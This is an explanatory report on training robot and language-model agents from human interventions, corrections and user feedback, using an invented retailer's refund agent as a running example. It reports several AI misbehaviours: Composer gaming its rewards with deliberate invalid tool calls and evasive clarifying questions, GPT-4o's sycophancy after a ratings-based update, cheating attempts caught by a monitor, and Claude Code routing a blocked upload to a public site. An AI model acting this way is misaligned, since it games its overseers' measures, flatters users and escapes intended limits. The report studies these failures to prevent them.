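D = recorded demonstrations
train the agent on D
for each round:
    for each step of each run:
        if the person has control:
            carry out the person's action
            add (what the agent could observe, the person's action) to D
        else:
            carry out the agent's action
    retrain the agent on D
```

The pseudocode pairs the person's action with what the agent could observe, although Kelly and colleagues note that the person usually knows more. If the supervisor denied a refund because he had seen a warehouse note that the agent never received, training on his denial will not teach the agent when to do the same.

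Kelly and colleagues compared their method, HG-DAgger, with behaviour cloning and DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. Each version of the learner started with 10,000 recorded actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On the car, behaviour cloning led to one collision and six departures from the road, DAgger led to one of each, and HG-DAgger led to none. The researchers warn that there was too little driving for firm conclusions.

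They also say that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which people cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger. Many software agents perform such tasks, since they can complete a payment before anyone has read it. Such an agent has to wait for approval, so the record will often contain a denial but no corrected action.

### What else an intervention can teach

HG-DAgger stores none of the agent's own steps, including those that made the person take over. Those steps can serve as negative evidence. The method in *RLIF* (2023) derives a reward from the person's decision to intervene and then applies reinforcement learning. It relies less on the quality of the person's actions than behaviour cloning does, because someone who performs a task badly can still recognise when the agent is going wrong.

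The simplest reward of this kind, *r*, is −1 for the action that triggers a takeover and 0 for every other action. A training program can then estimate *Q*, the long-run value of action *a* in situation *s*, by repeatedly applying a standard update:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the blame spreads backwards. If the run ends at the takeover and γ is 0.9, the action just before the takeover gets a value of −1, and the action four steps earlier gets about −0.66. Spreading the blame makes sense because, in the small robot pilot by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people stepped in only after progress had stalled. But it also penalises sound actions taken shortly before the takeover.

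An agent that learns only to avoid interventions may do so in unwelcome ways. The retailer's supervisors review refunds above £100, so the agent could avoid a denial by splitting a £120 refund into two payments of £60, or by refusing the refund itself. The retailer would therefore also have to reward correct outcomes and check for split payments. *RLIF* notes that the method also has unsolved safety problems, because an imperfect robot has to act under supervision in order to learn.

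Another approach keeps behaviour cloning but gives some steps more weight. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) introduced Sirius, a system in which robots work under human supervision and retrain on the resulting data, with weights that depend on the interventions. In general form, weighted behaviour cloning minimises

$$L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),a_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, $o_i$ is what the agent observed at step *i*, $a_i$ is the recorded action, ℓ measures how far the model's choice is from that action, and $w_i$ is the importance of the step. As an invented example, a refund run has 14 sound steps by the agent, three doubtful ones just before a takeover, and three by the supervisor. With equal weights, the supervisor's steps make up 15% of the total. If the sound steps get a weight of 1, the doubtful ones 0 and the supervisor's 5, his share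 rises to 52%.

HIL-SERL and RECAP combine several kinds of data. *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes HIL-SERL as reinforcement learning on a real robot while people intervene in real time. RECAP, which was used to train the robot model π\*0.6, learns from demonstrations, the robot's unaided runs and corrections people make by remote control. It conditions the model on each action's "advantage", an estimate of how much better the action is than what usually happens in that situation.

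Han and colleagues use a related method that shows how this can work in practice. A second model compares two moments in a run and estimates how much progress the robot made between them. The training program labels the 30% of steps in the original demonstrations with the most estimated progress as good and the others as poor, and adds the label to the robot's instruction. It then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,c^{\,b}),a\big)\right]$$

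where $c^{\,b}$ is the instruction *c* with the label *b* attached. The model thus learns both good and poor behaviour, but under different labels, and in use it always receives the "good" one. Every newly collected human segment also gets the "good" label automatically, so a mistaken correction would enter the training data as an example to follow.

Even a correct intervention may contain parts that the agent should not copy. People who control robots remotely often move them slowly because of network delays and clumsy controls. In *PathTime-VLA*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore used human demonstrations and corrections to teach a robot where to move, then used reinforcement learning to adjust its speed and refine its path. Over three tasks, the full method succeeded in 58 of 60 trials, compared with 57 for training on demonstrations and corrections alone, and its successful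 runs took 39–52% less time. Similarly, when a supervisor at the retailer chooses the right refund but sends the customer a curt message because 30 other cases are waiting, the agent should learn from the refund but not the message.

### What to keep from a corrected run

In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether to train on whole corrected runs or only on the parts a person controlled. Their two-armed mobile robot had to fold a cardboard box and hang up a jacket. It first learned from several hundred recordings of people doing the tasks with handheld grippers. These recordings captured people's movements but not the forces they used. An operator then corrected the robot as it worked, and the researchers collected 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds.

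They scored each task by the stages completed, with harder stages worth more, and averaged the scores for the two tasks:

| Training data | Before corrections | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings and whole corrected runs | 6.82% | 50.68% | 79.77% |
| Human recordings and intervention segments only | 6.82% | 47.27% | 69.77% |
| Whole corrected runs, without human recordings | n/a | n/a | 73.41% |

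Training on whole runs improved results by ten percentage points after the second round. Whole runs also contain more data, so the experiment can't show whether the robot's own steps were especially useful or whether more examples of any kind would have helped. Each version had only 20 trials per task. The good result without human recordings could also be misleading, because the robot first needed those recordings to become competent enough for people to correct.

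Liu and colleagues kept only runs that ended in success, which may not be a strict enough filter. In *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a person corrects a robot by drawing a path on its camera image, marking a target or giving a rough direction. A small model turns this hint into a draft movement, and the robot's own model refines it. The hint doesn't change any weights, so any lasting improvement comes from later training on the corrected runs.

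Some corrected runs succeeded only after hesitation, repeated grasps and long detours. Zou and colleagues scored each run by its similarity to an expert's run and subtracted points for unnecessary length. They trained one version on 20 successful runs selected by this score and another on 20 successful runs chosen at random. The selected runs gave better results on all three tasks, and the random runs made the robot's movements jerkier.

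With filtering, two or three rounds of correction raised the success of the robot model π0.5 by an average of 15.5% over three tasks and reduced the average number of interventions from 2.86 to 1.60. For three different models on one of those tasks, putting bread into a toaster, success rose by 21.3% and interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47. After a five-minute introduction, six people who had never used the system did about as well on the bread task as experienced users, though they intervened more often.

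If the retailer keeps whole runs, it should not train the agent to repeat the bad proposal that a supervisor denied, because the agent might learn to propose the wrong card, wait for the denial and then choose the right one. The training program can leave the bad proposal in the context, so that the later steps make sense, but give it a weight of zero.

### Mixing old and new examples

An agent trained only on corrections may forget how to handle ordinary cases. Most of these projects therefore mix in older data, but in different proportions. Zou and colleagues followed earlier work in using equal parts of original demonstrations and filtered new runs. In their *Reward-DAgger* simulations, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) drew 30% of the training examples from the original demonstrations and 70% from corrections. Liu and colleagues retrained their model from scratch after each round and gave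 every example the same chance of selection.

These proportions are starting points, since the right one depends heavily on the number of corrections. Li and colleagues added 3,000 actions by an expert in each round of their simulations. Suppose the retailer has only 90 corrections and 10,000 ordinary refunds. With equal chances, corrections would make up 0.9% of the training examples and might have little effect. With a 30/70 mix, the training program would select each correction about 260 times as often as each ordinary refund, and the model might just memorise those 90 cases. The retailer could start with a smaller share of corrections, perhaps 10–20%, and write more variations on the corrected cases.

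Retraining can also make an agent worse. Li and colleagues tested three methods on a real robot arm. In all three, software decided when to call for a person, and the robot then retrained on that person's actions. The table gives the robot's unaided success rate before retraining and after each of two rounds:

| Task | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% → 75% → 80% | 65% → 70% → 55% | 65% → 75% → 70% |
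| Put a marker in a cup | 20% → 30% → 40% | 20% → 25% → 25% | 20% → 35% → 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% → 40% → 45% | 35% → 35% → 50% | 35% → 20% → 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% → 85% → 90% | 75% → 70% → 80% | 75% → 70% → 80% |

Only Reward-DAgger improved on every task in every round. With ThriftyDAgger, the success rate on block stacking ended ten percentage points below where it started. Each percentage is based on only 20 runs, so a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. Some of the gains and declines may therefore be due to chance.

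To detect lost skills, the retailer needs a fixed set of cases that it never uses for training, and it should compare the old and new agents case by case. If each handles 470 of 500 cases correctly, the new one may still fail 20 that the old one handled correctly. For each correction, the set should also include cases that call for the opposite decision. An agent that refuses every claim made between 31 and 60 days after purchase would be right to refuse disappointed customers but wrong to refuse those with a faulty machine. Similarly, the retrained models in the study by Zavattari and colleagues stopped asking questions that they needed to ask.

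### When the agent should ask for help

A person who has to watch a robot constantly saves little time, so several research groups have tried to automate the call for help. One possible trigger is the agent's uncertainty, which Kelly and colleagues measured as the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task. They set a threshold at the average disagreement during the most recent quarter of the human takeovers. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times as high when the car started in a situation above the threshold as when it started below it. However, such measures may need adjusting after every round of training.

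Reward-DAgger uses progress instead. A separate model watches the camera images and estimates how much of the task the robot has finished, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system calls a person in either of two situations:

- Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost continuously and has dropped by at least 0.05, as when the robot lets go of an object.
- Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp.

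The researchers chose these settings on simulated tasks and used them unchanged on the real robot, before and after retraining. But the system can respond only after something has gone wrong, and a stalled robot may continue for several seconds before help arrives. A refund agent could use a similar trigger for stalled work, such as five order lookups in a row without a decision, but a drop in progress would reveal a wrong payment only after the money had been sent.

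To compare systems that ask for different amounts of help, Li and colleagues use "return on human effort":

$$\text{ROHE}=\frac{p}{1+h}$$

where *p* is the success rate of the robot and the person together, and *h* is the share of runs in which the person intervenes. A pair that succeeds in 90% of runs with help in 40% of them scores 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. A robot that always succeeds but needs help every time scores 0.5, and so does one that works alone and fails half the time. A retailer that pays for each failure would probably not consider these equally good. The measure also says little about the robot by itself. In block stacking, Reward-DAgger's unaided success rose from 75% to 80% in the second round while its return on human effort fell from 0.731 to 0.643. In the real-robot tests, the researchers counted a run as rescued if a human annotator judged that an expert could still have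 saved it, so the scores do not come from completed rescues.

When a person takes over affects what the agent can learn. If they take over too early, much of the demonstration repeats what the robot can already do, and if they wait too long, it may begin after the difficult part. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with a robot that had to open a drawer and grasp an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. They fixed the takeover at one of six moments and kept the total number of expert actions the same. After retraining, the robot succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had taken over at step 80.

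Their system calls for help when a score of how unusual the model's internal activity looks exceeds a threshold *c*. After each intervention, it adjusts the threshold:

$$c_{\text{new}}=c\,e^{-ky}$$

Here *k* is a fixed step size. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, help came too late, so *y* is 1 and the threshold falls. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, help came too early, so *y* is −1 and the threshold rises. Otherwise, *y* is 0. With *k* = 0.1, each adjustment changes the threshold by about 10%.

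TimelyDAgger led to the highest success rate after retraining in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. In 12 of the 15, a version of HG-DAgger did worse than simply copying complete demonstrations with the same number of expert actions. This is weak evidence against human judgement, because the test replaced the person with a fixed rule that waited for signs of failure, but it does suggest that late takeovers are poor training material. TimelyDAgger also did best in a further test where a real robot plugged in a cable, though this evidence is weaker because the researchers reported selected sequences of 30 trials for each method.

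An organisation can also collect corrections before it lets the agent act. In *HIL-UMI*, an operator does the task with a handheld gripper while the robot's model predicts its own actions from the same camera images. When the two differ by more than a set amount, the operator records a new demonstration from that point. Collecting data this way was 5.63 times as fast as collecting it on the robot with HG-DAgger, and gave better results on a table-clearing task. The retailer could have its agent propose actions in the background while staff handle refunds, and save the cases where the proposal differs from what staff did. Customers would face no risk, but the records would cover only the situations that staff get into, so this can't fully replace runs in which the agent acts.

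### When to stop collecting corrections

*DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that learned to fold several kinds of clothing. A person took over when the robot reached an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, and the team added those corrections to the training data after each round. The researchers expect interventions to become rarer as the robot improves, and suggest using the intervention rate to judge whether to collect more data. The rate takes no extra work to measure, but it can also fall because people have become less attentive.

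A large fall in the intervention rate can also reflect a high starting rate. In *ARMADA* (2025), the rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more intervention at the start because of the way it rewinds a robot after a failure, so its rate had further to fall.

The intervention rate can stay high while a robot is learning quickly. Liu and colleagues found that each round of corrections let their robot reach later stages of a task, where it met new problems. A team that watched only the number of interventions might conclude that training had stopped working. A safer rule is to stop when a new batch of corrections doesn't improve the agent's unaided results on a fixed test. If 50 corrections raise the refund agent's score from 80% to 88% and the next 50 raise it to 88.5%, the retailer should probably use its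 supervisors' time for something else.

### What carries over to software agents

Software agents also compound their errors. The refund agent reads its own earlier notes at each step, so a wrong order number can cause errors in every later step. The retailer should therefore collect corrections from the agent's own runs rather than rely only on recordings of staff at work.

Correct actions may be easier to collect for software agents than for robots. The retailer can save a refund case exactly as it stood and ask a supervisor the next day what the agent should have done, whereas a driver has to respond while the car is moving. Kelly and colleagues objected to DAgger because people steer badly when they can't feel the car respond, but a supervisor reading a refund case doesn't have that problem. DAgger's original form may therefore suit software better than HG-DAgger does. It would also add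 the correct action to a denial that gave none, so the agent would have an example to copy.

Measures of similarity are harder to transfer. A millimetre's difference between two robot movements usually doesn't change their effect, but card numbers that differ by one digit may belong to different people. The retailer should detect disagreement between its agent and its staff by comparing the decision, the amount and the destination separately, and ignoring differences in wording.

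Refund rules also change, unlike the physics of folding a box. A correction from March may be wrong by June, so the retailer should use the version number in each record to remove outdated examples before every round of training. The risk of losing skills may also be greater for the retailer's model. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and could start again from scratch. The retailer would be adjusting a general language model, and could unknowingly damage some of the many abilities that its refund records don't cover.

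The bounds for DAgger compare the learner with the supervisor, so a good bound doesn't help if the supervisor is wrong. Robot researchers can see whether the box is folded, but in the retailer's log a wrongly refused refund looks just like a correctly refused one. The retailer should therefore train only on interventions that a second reviewer has upheld.

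## Retraining language-model agents on what users correct

Unlike corrections to robots, which are movements, corrections to language-model agents are usually text, such as a changed amount, a rewritten letter or a complaint in the customer's next message. Before a training program can use a correction, someone has to decide whether to treat it as an example to copy, half of a comparison or a score. Each choice assumes something different about why the person intervened.

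### Three kinds of training data from one refund

In one of the retailer's 90 records of broken rules (the details are invented, like all the retailer's figures), a customer wants to return a £140 stand mixer after 45 days because it is louder than she expected. The agent proposes a full refund. The supervisor changes this to a refusal that cites the 30-day limit, and types "works as designed". Let *x* be everything the agent could see, *y* its proposed refund and *y′* the supervisor's refusal.

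To make an example to copy, the retailer keeps *x* and *y′* and discards *y*. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{copy}}=-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$$

averaged over all records, where $\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights θ responds to *x* with *y′*. If training raises the probability of the refusal from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69. This is behaviour cloning applied to text. It assumes that the supervisor's version is right in every part. If he corrected the decision but left a wrong date in the letter, the agent will learn the wrong date too.

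A preference pair keeps all three parts and marks *y′* as better than *y*. A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$L_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before retraining, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the new model stays to the old one. Suppose retraining raises the probability of the refusal from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers that of the refund from 0.6 to 0.3. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. Training on the pair requires only that the supervisor preferred his version to the agent's, so the pair can still be useful if he fixed the worst problem and ignored the rest.

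A reward is a single number for *y*, such as −1 for a denial. It is the only one of the three that the retailer can build from a denial alone, because the other two need a *y′*. The number is misleading if the person intervened because the customer had changed her mind, and not because the action was bad. For edits, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the amount of editing as a penalty. This suits essays better than payments, because changing the card number in a twelve-word instruction alters only one word, while making a letter friendlier might alter half its words without changing the decision. The retailer should set separate penalties for a wrong decision, amount or destination.

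All three forms mislead the agent if the supervisor relied on a fact missing from *x*.

Misra and colleagues compared examples and pairs on two writing tasks, with a language model playing the user. A "strong" user fixed everything that broke the user's preferences, and a "weak" user fixed only some of it. The researchers then measured how much editing the strong user had to do on new responses, relative to their length:

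| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Examples | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, copying the edits helped a great deal if the user was thorough, but otherwise hardly at all. Training on pairs depended less on how thorough the user was, but the resulting models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Combining the losses worked best for summaries, though not for emails with a weak user. The researchers did not test the reward form because it was difficult to implement.

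### Training on the reactions of live users

Cursor frequently updates Composer, its coding model, using rewards drawn from users' sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each five-hour cycle turns billions of tokens, or fragments of text, into these rewards. The company tests each new version before release. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and some users may have complained less only because the answers came faster. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software for similar training that uses a simpler signal, whether the user accepted or rejected a response.

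Composer learned to exploit its rewards in two ways. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, so Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit risked a penalty. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. A refund agent could similarly put off a decision by asking the customer for one more photograph, so the retailer should track the share of cases that end in a decision.

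Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 also found unexpected exploits in its synthetic coding tasks. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to notice with live users, who complain when their work doesn't get done. But complaints help only if users dislike the exploit.

A five-hour cycle also requires quick feedback. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but the retailer's workshop may take weeks to find out whether a mixer was faulty, so a monthly cycle would suit the retailer better.

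*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets two training signals from the user's next message. A judging model scores the agent's previous response as +1, −1 or 0. If the message contains usable advice, the judge also condenses it into a hint, such as "check the file first". The training program compares the probabilities the agent assigns to each possible word with and without the hint, then adjusts the weights so that the probabilities without the hint move closer to those with it.

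Their system starts a training step after every 16 samples. The researchers tested it on a small model with three simulated users: a student who wanted homework that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions needed before the agent's first response suited the user three times in a row:

| Method | Users share one model | Each user has a model |
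|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes (Mem0), no retraining | 14.5 | 15.1 |

With separate models, storing notes about the user worked as quickly as retraining, so a retailer that wants its agent to match one supervisor's taste has reason to try notes first. The preferences in this test were simple, such as avoiding bold text or writing at least 100 tokens, and real ones may take longer to learn. In another test, on tool use, responses grew longer during training. By the end, half exceeded the length limit when the researchers did not cap the size of each update, compared with a fifth when they did.

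Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a judge nor a hint. They show the model the user's follow-up message and score every token of the earlier response:

$$\text{score}=\log p_{\text{after}}-\log p_{\text{before}}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability the model originally gave the token, and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the probability it gives the same token after seeing the follow-up. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence and objects. If the objection lowered the probability of an extra word from 0.4 to 0.1 (invented numbers), that word would score −1.39, and training would make it less likely next time.

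The researchers used 14,000 stored conversations with real users, so their main test did not update the models during live use. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on the helpfulness test but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on the hard prompts. When the researchers instead trained it to copy the logged responses, its helpfulness score halved to 18.9%. Older models had written those responses, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Logs of an agent's actions are therefore poor training examples unless someone has checked them.

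### Correcting the first wrong step

When a reward depends only on the final result, training treats every step of a failed run as equally bad. A refund agent that made 12 sound steps and one bad one would become less likely to repeat any of the 13. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, try to correct only the faulty step in mathematical reasoning. The name is short for "intervention training", but the interventions come from the model, not from people. The method has five steps:

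1. The model attempts a hard problem and gets it wrong.
2. The same model compares its attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement.
3. The researchers keep the replacement if at least one of 32 continuations from it reaches the right answer.
4. Supervised training copies the model's own steps up to the error, followed by the replacement.
5. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers.

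The replacements helped. Of 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, it solved 29 when it continued from the wrong step and 80 when it continued from the replacement. Without a reference solution to consult, the model wrote weaker replacements and solved 47. In the retailer's case, a supervisor's upheld correction could serve as the reference.

Yang and colleagues also tested which parts of a corrected attempt a model should learn to copy. After supervised training on the earlier steps and the replacement, the model solved 202 of 235 problems. It solved 162 when the earlier steps were left out, and 111 when the rest of the solution was added. Liu and colleagues found that robots, by contrast, did better after training on whole corrected runs. The retailer would therefore have to try both approaches.

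Over four sets of test problems, the model's average score rose from 25.1 to 34.9 with interventions and reinforcement learning, and to 32.0 with reinforcement learning alone, so most of the improvement did not require the interventions. On one set, IMO-AnswerBench, the score rose from 11.7% to 25.6% with interventions and to 23.5% without them. The researchers tested the model on only 40 problems from that set, so the difference is less than one problem.

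Training the model to copy the reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave an average of 21.2, worse than no training at all. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on text very unlike the model's own disturbs what it has already learned. If this also applies to refunds, the retailer should keep the agent's wording wherever it was acceptable and change only the faulty step, instead of training on letters senior staff wrote from scratch.

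### When users' approval made a model worse

User feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

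Adding a reward for user ratings can change which answer scores higher overall, even if the original reward stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 1.15 to 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering answer does, by 1.5 to 1.4.

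The update did well in OpenAI's tests on stored prompts, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, so it probably shared their bias. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear within two days, and restoring the old model took about 24 hours.

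A week after the release, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to offer users an optional trial phase and give more weight to hands-on testing. It had said earlier that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it announced all these changes before it could show that they worked.

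The retailer's customers will also give high ratings to an agent that pays refunds they aren't entitled to. Ratings may help the retailer improve the tone of its letters, but it should not use them to reward decisions. The retailer should test a new version of the agent on decisions that a second reviewer has checked.

### Training away a known failure

A developer who already knows which failure to remove can train against tests instead of users' reactions. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on AI agents that search for suitable training methods. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, as did an earlier agent for the same purpose by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures:

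| Failure | What the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Saying something the model has evidence is false |
| Hallucination | Claims that the source does not support |
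| Social bias | Content that depends on a person's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Misusing personal information |
| Reward hacking | Meeting the measured goal but not the intended one |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers without the knowledge to support them |

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

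$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over. A retailer that wants to remove one fault should therefore build several different kinds of test from its records.

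The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with safety research experience, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer test, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups of runs did about equally well.

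Some of the improvements came with lower scores for following precise instructions, which fell in all ten cases and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost abilities because, with 200 test prompts, it could reject only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result.

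In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that model's score on simulated conversations to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. This result is less convincing than the tests on unseen problems because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same score. All of these methods also need a failure that someone has already identified and can measure. Intervention records can help a developer find such failures, but the study did not use any.

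### Silence, busy users and disagreement

An easy mistake in building a dataset is to count every action that nobody stopped as a good example. In the retailer's busy week, supervisors allowed 1,940 refunds, of which about 78 were bad. If the retailer used all of them as good examples, it would mislabel nearly twice as many bad refunds as the 40 that supervisors rightly denied. The retailer should label an action "approved" only if there is evidence that someone reviewed it, and give unreviewed actions no weight in training. Its random audits can supply reliable examples of good refunds.

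Silence in a conversation is just as ambiguous. Kleine Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations available to them because those ended after one response. Their method also learns almost nothing from an unrelated reply, such as when a user asks for an email and then poses a sum. But it sometimes treats a change of subject as weak approval, so a team should check how its system scores such replies.

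People who correct the agent often can dominate the data. Suppose five supervisors make 500 corrections and one of them makes 300. If every correction has equal weight, his make up 60% of the training data. If the retailer uses at most 100 from each supervisor, chosen at random, his share falls to a third. This limit also makes manipulation harder. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated interactions, and that their method can't distinguish such users from honest ones. The retailer should use customers' complaints to find cases for review, and train only on what its reviewers decide.

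Even careful reviewers may disagree. If half prefer a brief letter and half an apologetic one, the preference pairs cancel out, and the loss is lowest when the model doesn't change. If a clear majority prefers one style, the agent learns that style, and the other reviewers keep correcting the agent. An agent updated after every message may follow whoever spoke last. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour too.

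OpenAI concluded that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and planned to offer several. The retailer can likewise vary the agent's style by storing each supervisor's preferences in the scaffold. Refund eligibility should not vary by supervisor, because two customers with the same claim should get the same answer. A manager has to settle disagreements about eligibility first, as with the airline's compensation rule.

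### Protecting other skills

Retraining on corrections can damage unrelated abilities, as the drops in coding and instruction-following show. To reduce this risk, the retailer can mix in ordinary cases, keep the corrected text close to the agent's original wording and, as Cursor does, test every new version before release.

The test set has to be large enough to reveal the losses that matter. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% reliably, the retailer would need nearly 3,000 cases for each version, or fewer if it compares both versions on the same cases. The test set should also include tasks that supervisors rarely correct, such as reading foreign addresses or calculating partial refunds. Supervisors don't write corrections for these tasks while the agent does them well, so the training data will contain little to preserve the agent's ability to do them.

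## Revising a written policy or adding a rule

Of the retailer's 400 interventions, 150 call for a change to its written policy. In 60 of these, no rule covered the case, and in the other 90 the agent obeyed a rule that the retailer no longer wants. (All figures for the retailer are invented.) A manager can edit a rule in minutes, but a badly worded one may turn away hundreds of customers before anyone notices. A careful revision has seven steps:

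1. Group the interventions that share a cause.
2. State the principle that the reviewers applied.
3. Draft the narrowest rule that captures it.
4. Back-test the rule, which means running it over past records to see what it would have stopped.
5. Try it in warning-only mode, where it flags actions but stops none.
6. Release it with a named owner and a review date.
7. Retire it when it no longer earns its cost.

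### From a group of denials to a draft

In 54 of the 60 cases that no rule covered, the agent had proposed to send money to a card other than the one used to buy the goods. The remaining six have nothing in common, so the retailer leaves such cases to its supervisors instead of writing a rule for each.

The 54 denials don't show which principle the supervisors were applying. It might have been that the card numbers must match, or that the money must return to the person who paid. These principles lead to different decisions when a customer's bank has replaced an expired card. The retailer can ask each reviewer to write down the principle independently and then apply it to a few new borderline cases. If the reviewers disagree about those cases, they aren't ready to write a rule.

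OpenAI applies a similar standard to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a reader should be able to take a realistic request and write a response that another reader recognises as clearly allowed or not allowed. The document pairs many of its rules with short examples, often about a hard case. Good examples are hard to write. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have such obvious answers that they don't help with difficult cases. For the retailer, an example about a replaced card would be more useful than one about a £900 refund to a stranger.

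The reviewers agree that money should return to the person who paid. The retailer drafts a rule against refunds to any card other than the one used for the order. This rule is narrower than sending every order with changed customer details to a supervisor, but it could also be too narrow. If it mentions only cards, the agent might offer a voucher to someone else's email address instead. Anthropic describes a similar workaround by Claude Code, which tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. A list of forbidden sites would have stopped this only if someone had thought to include that site.

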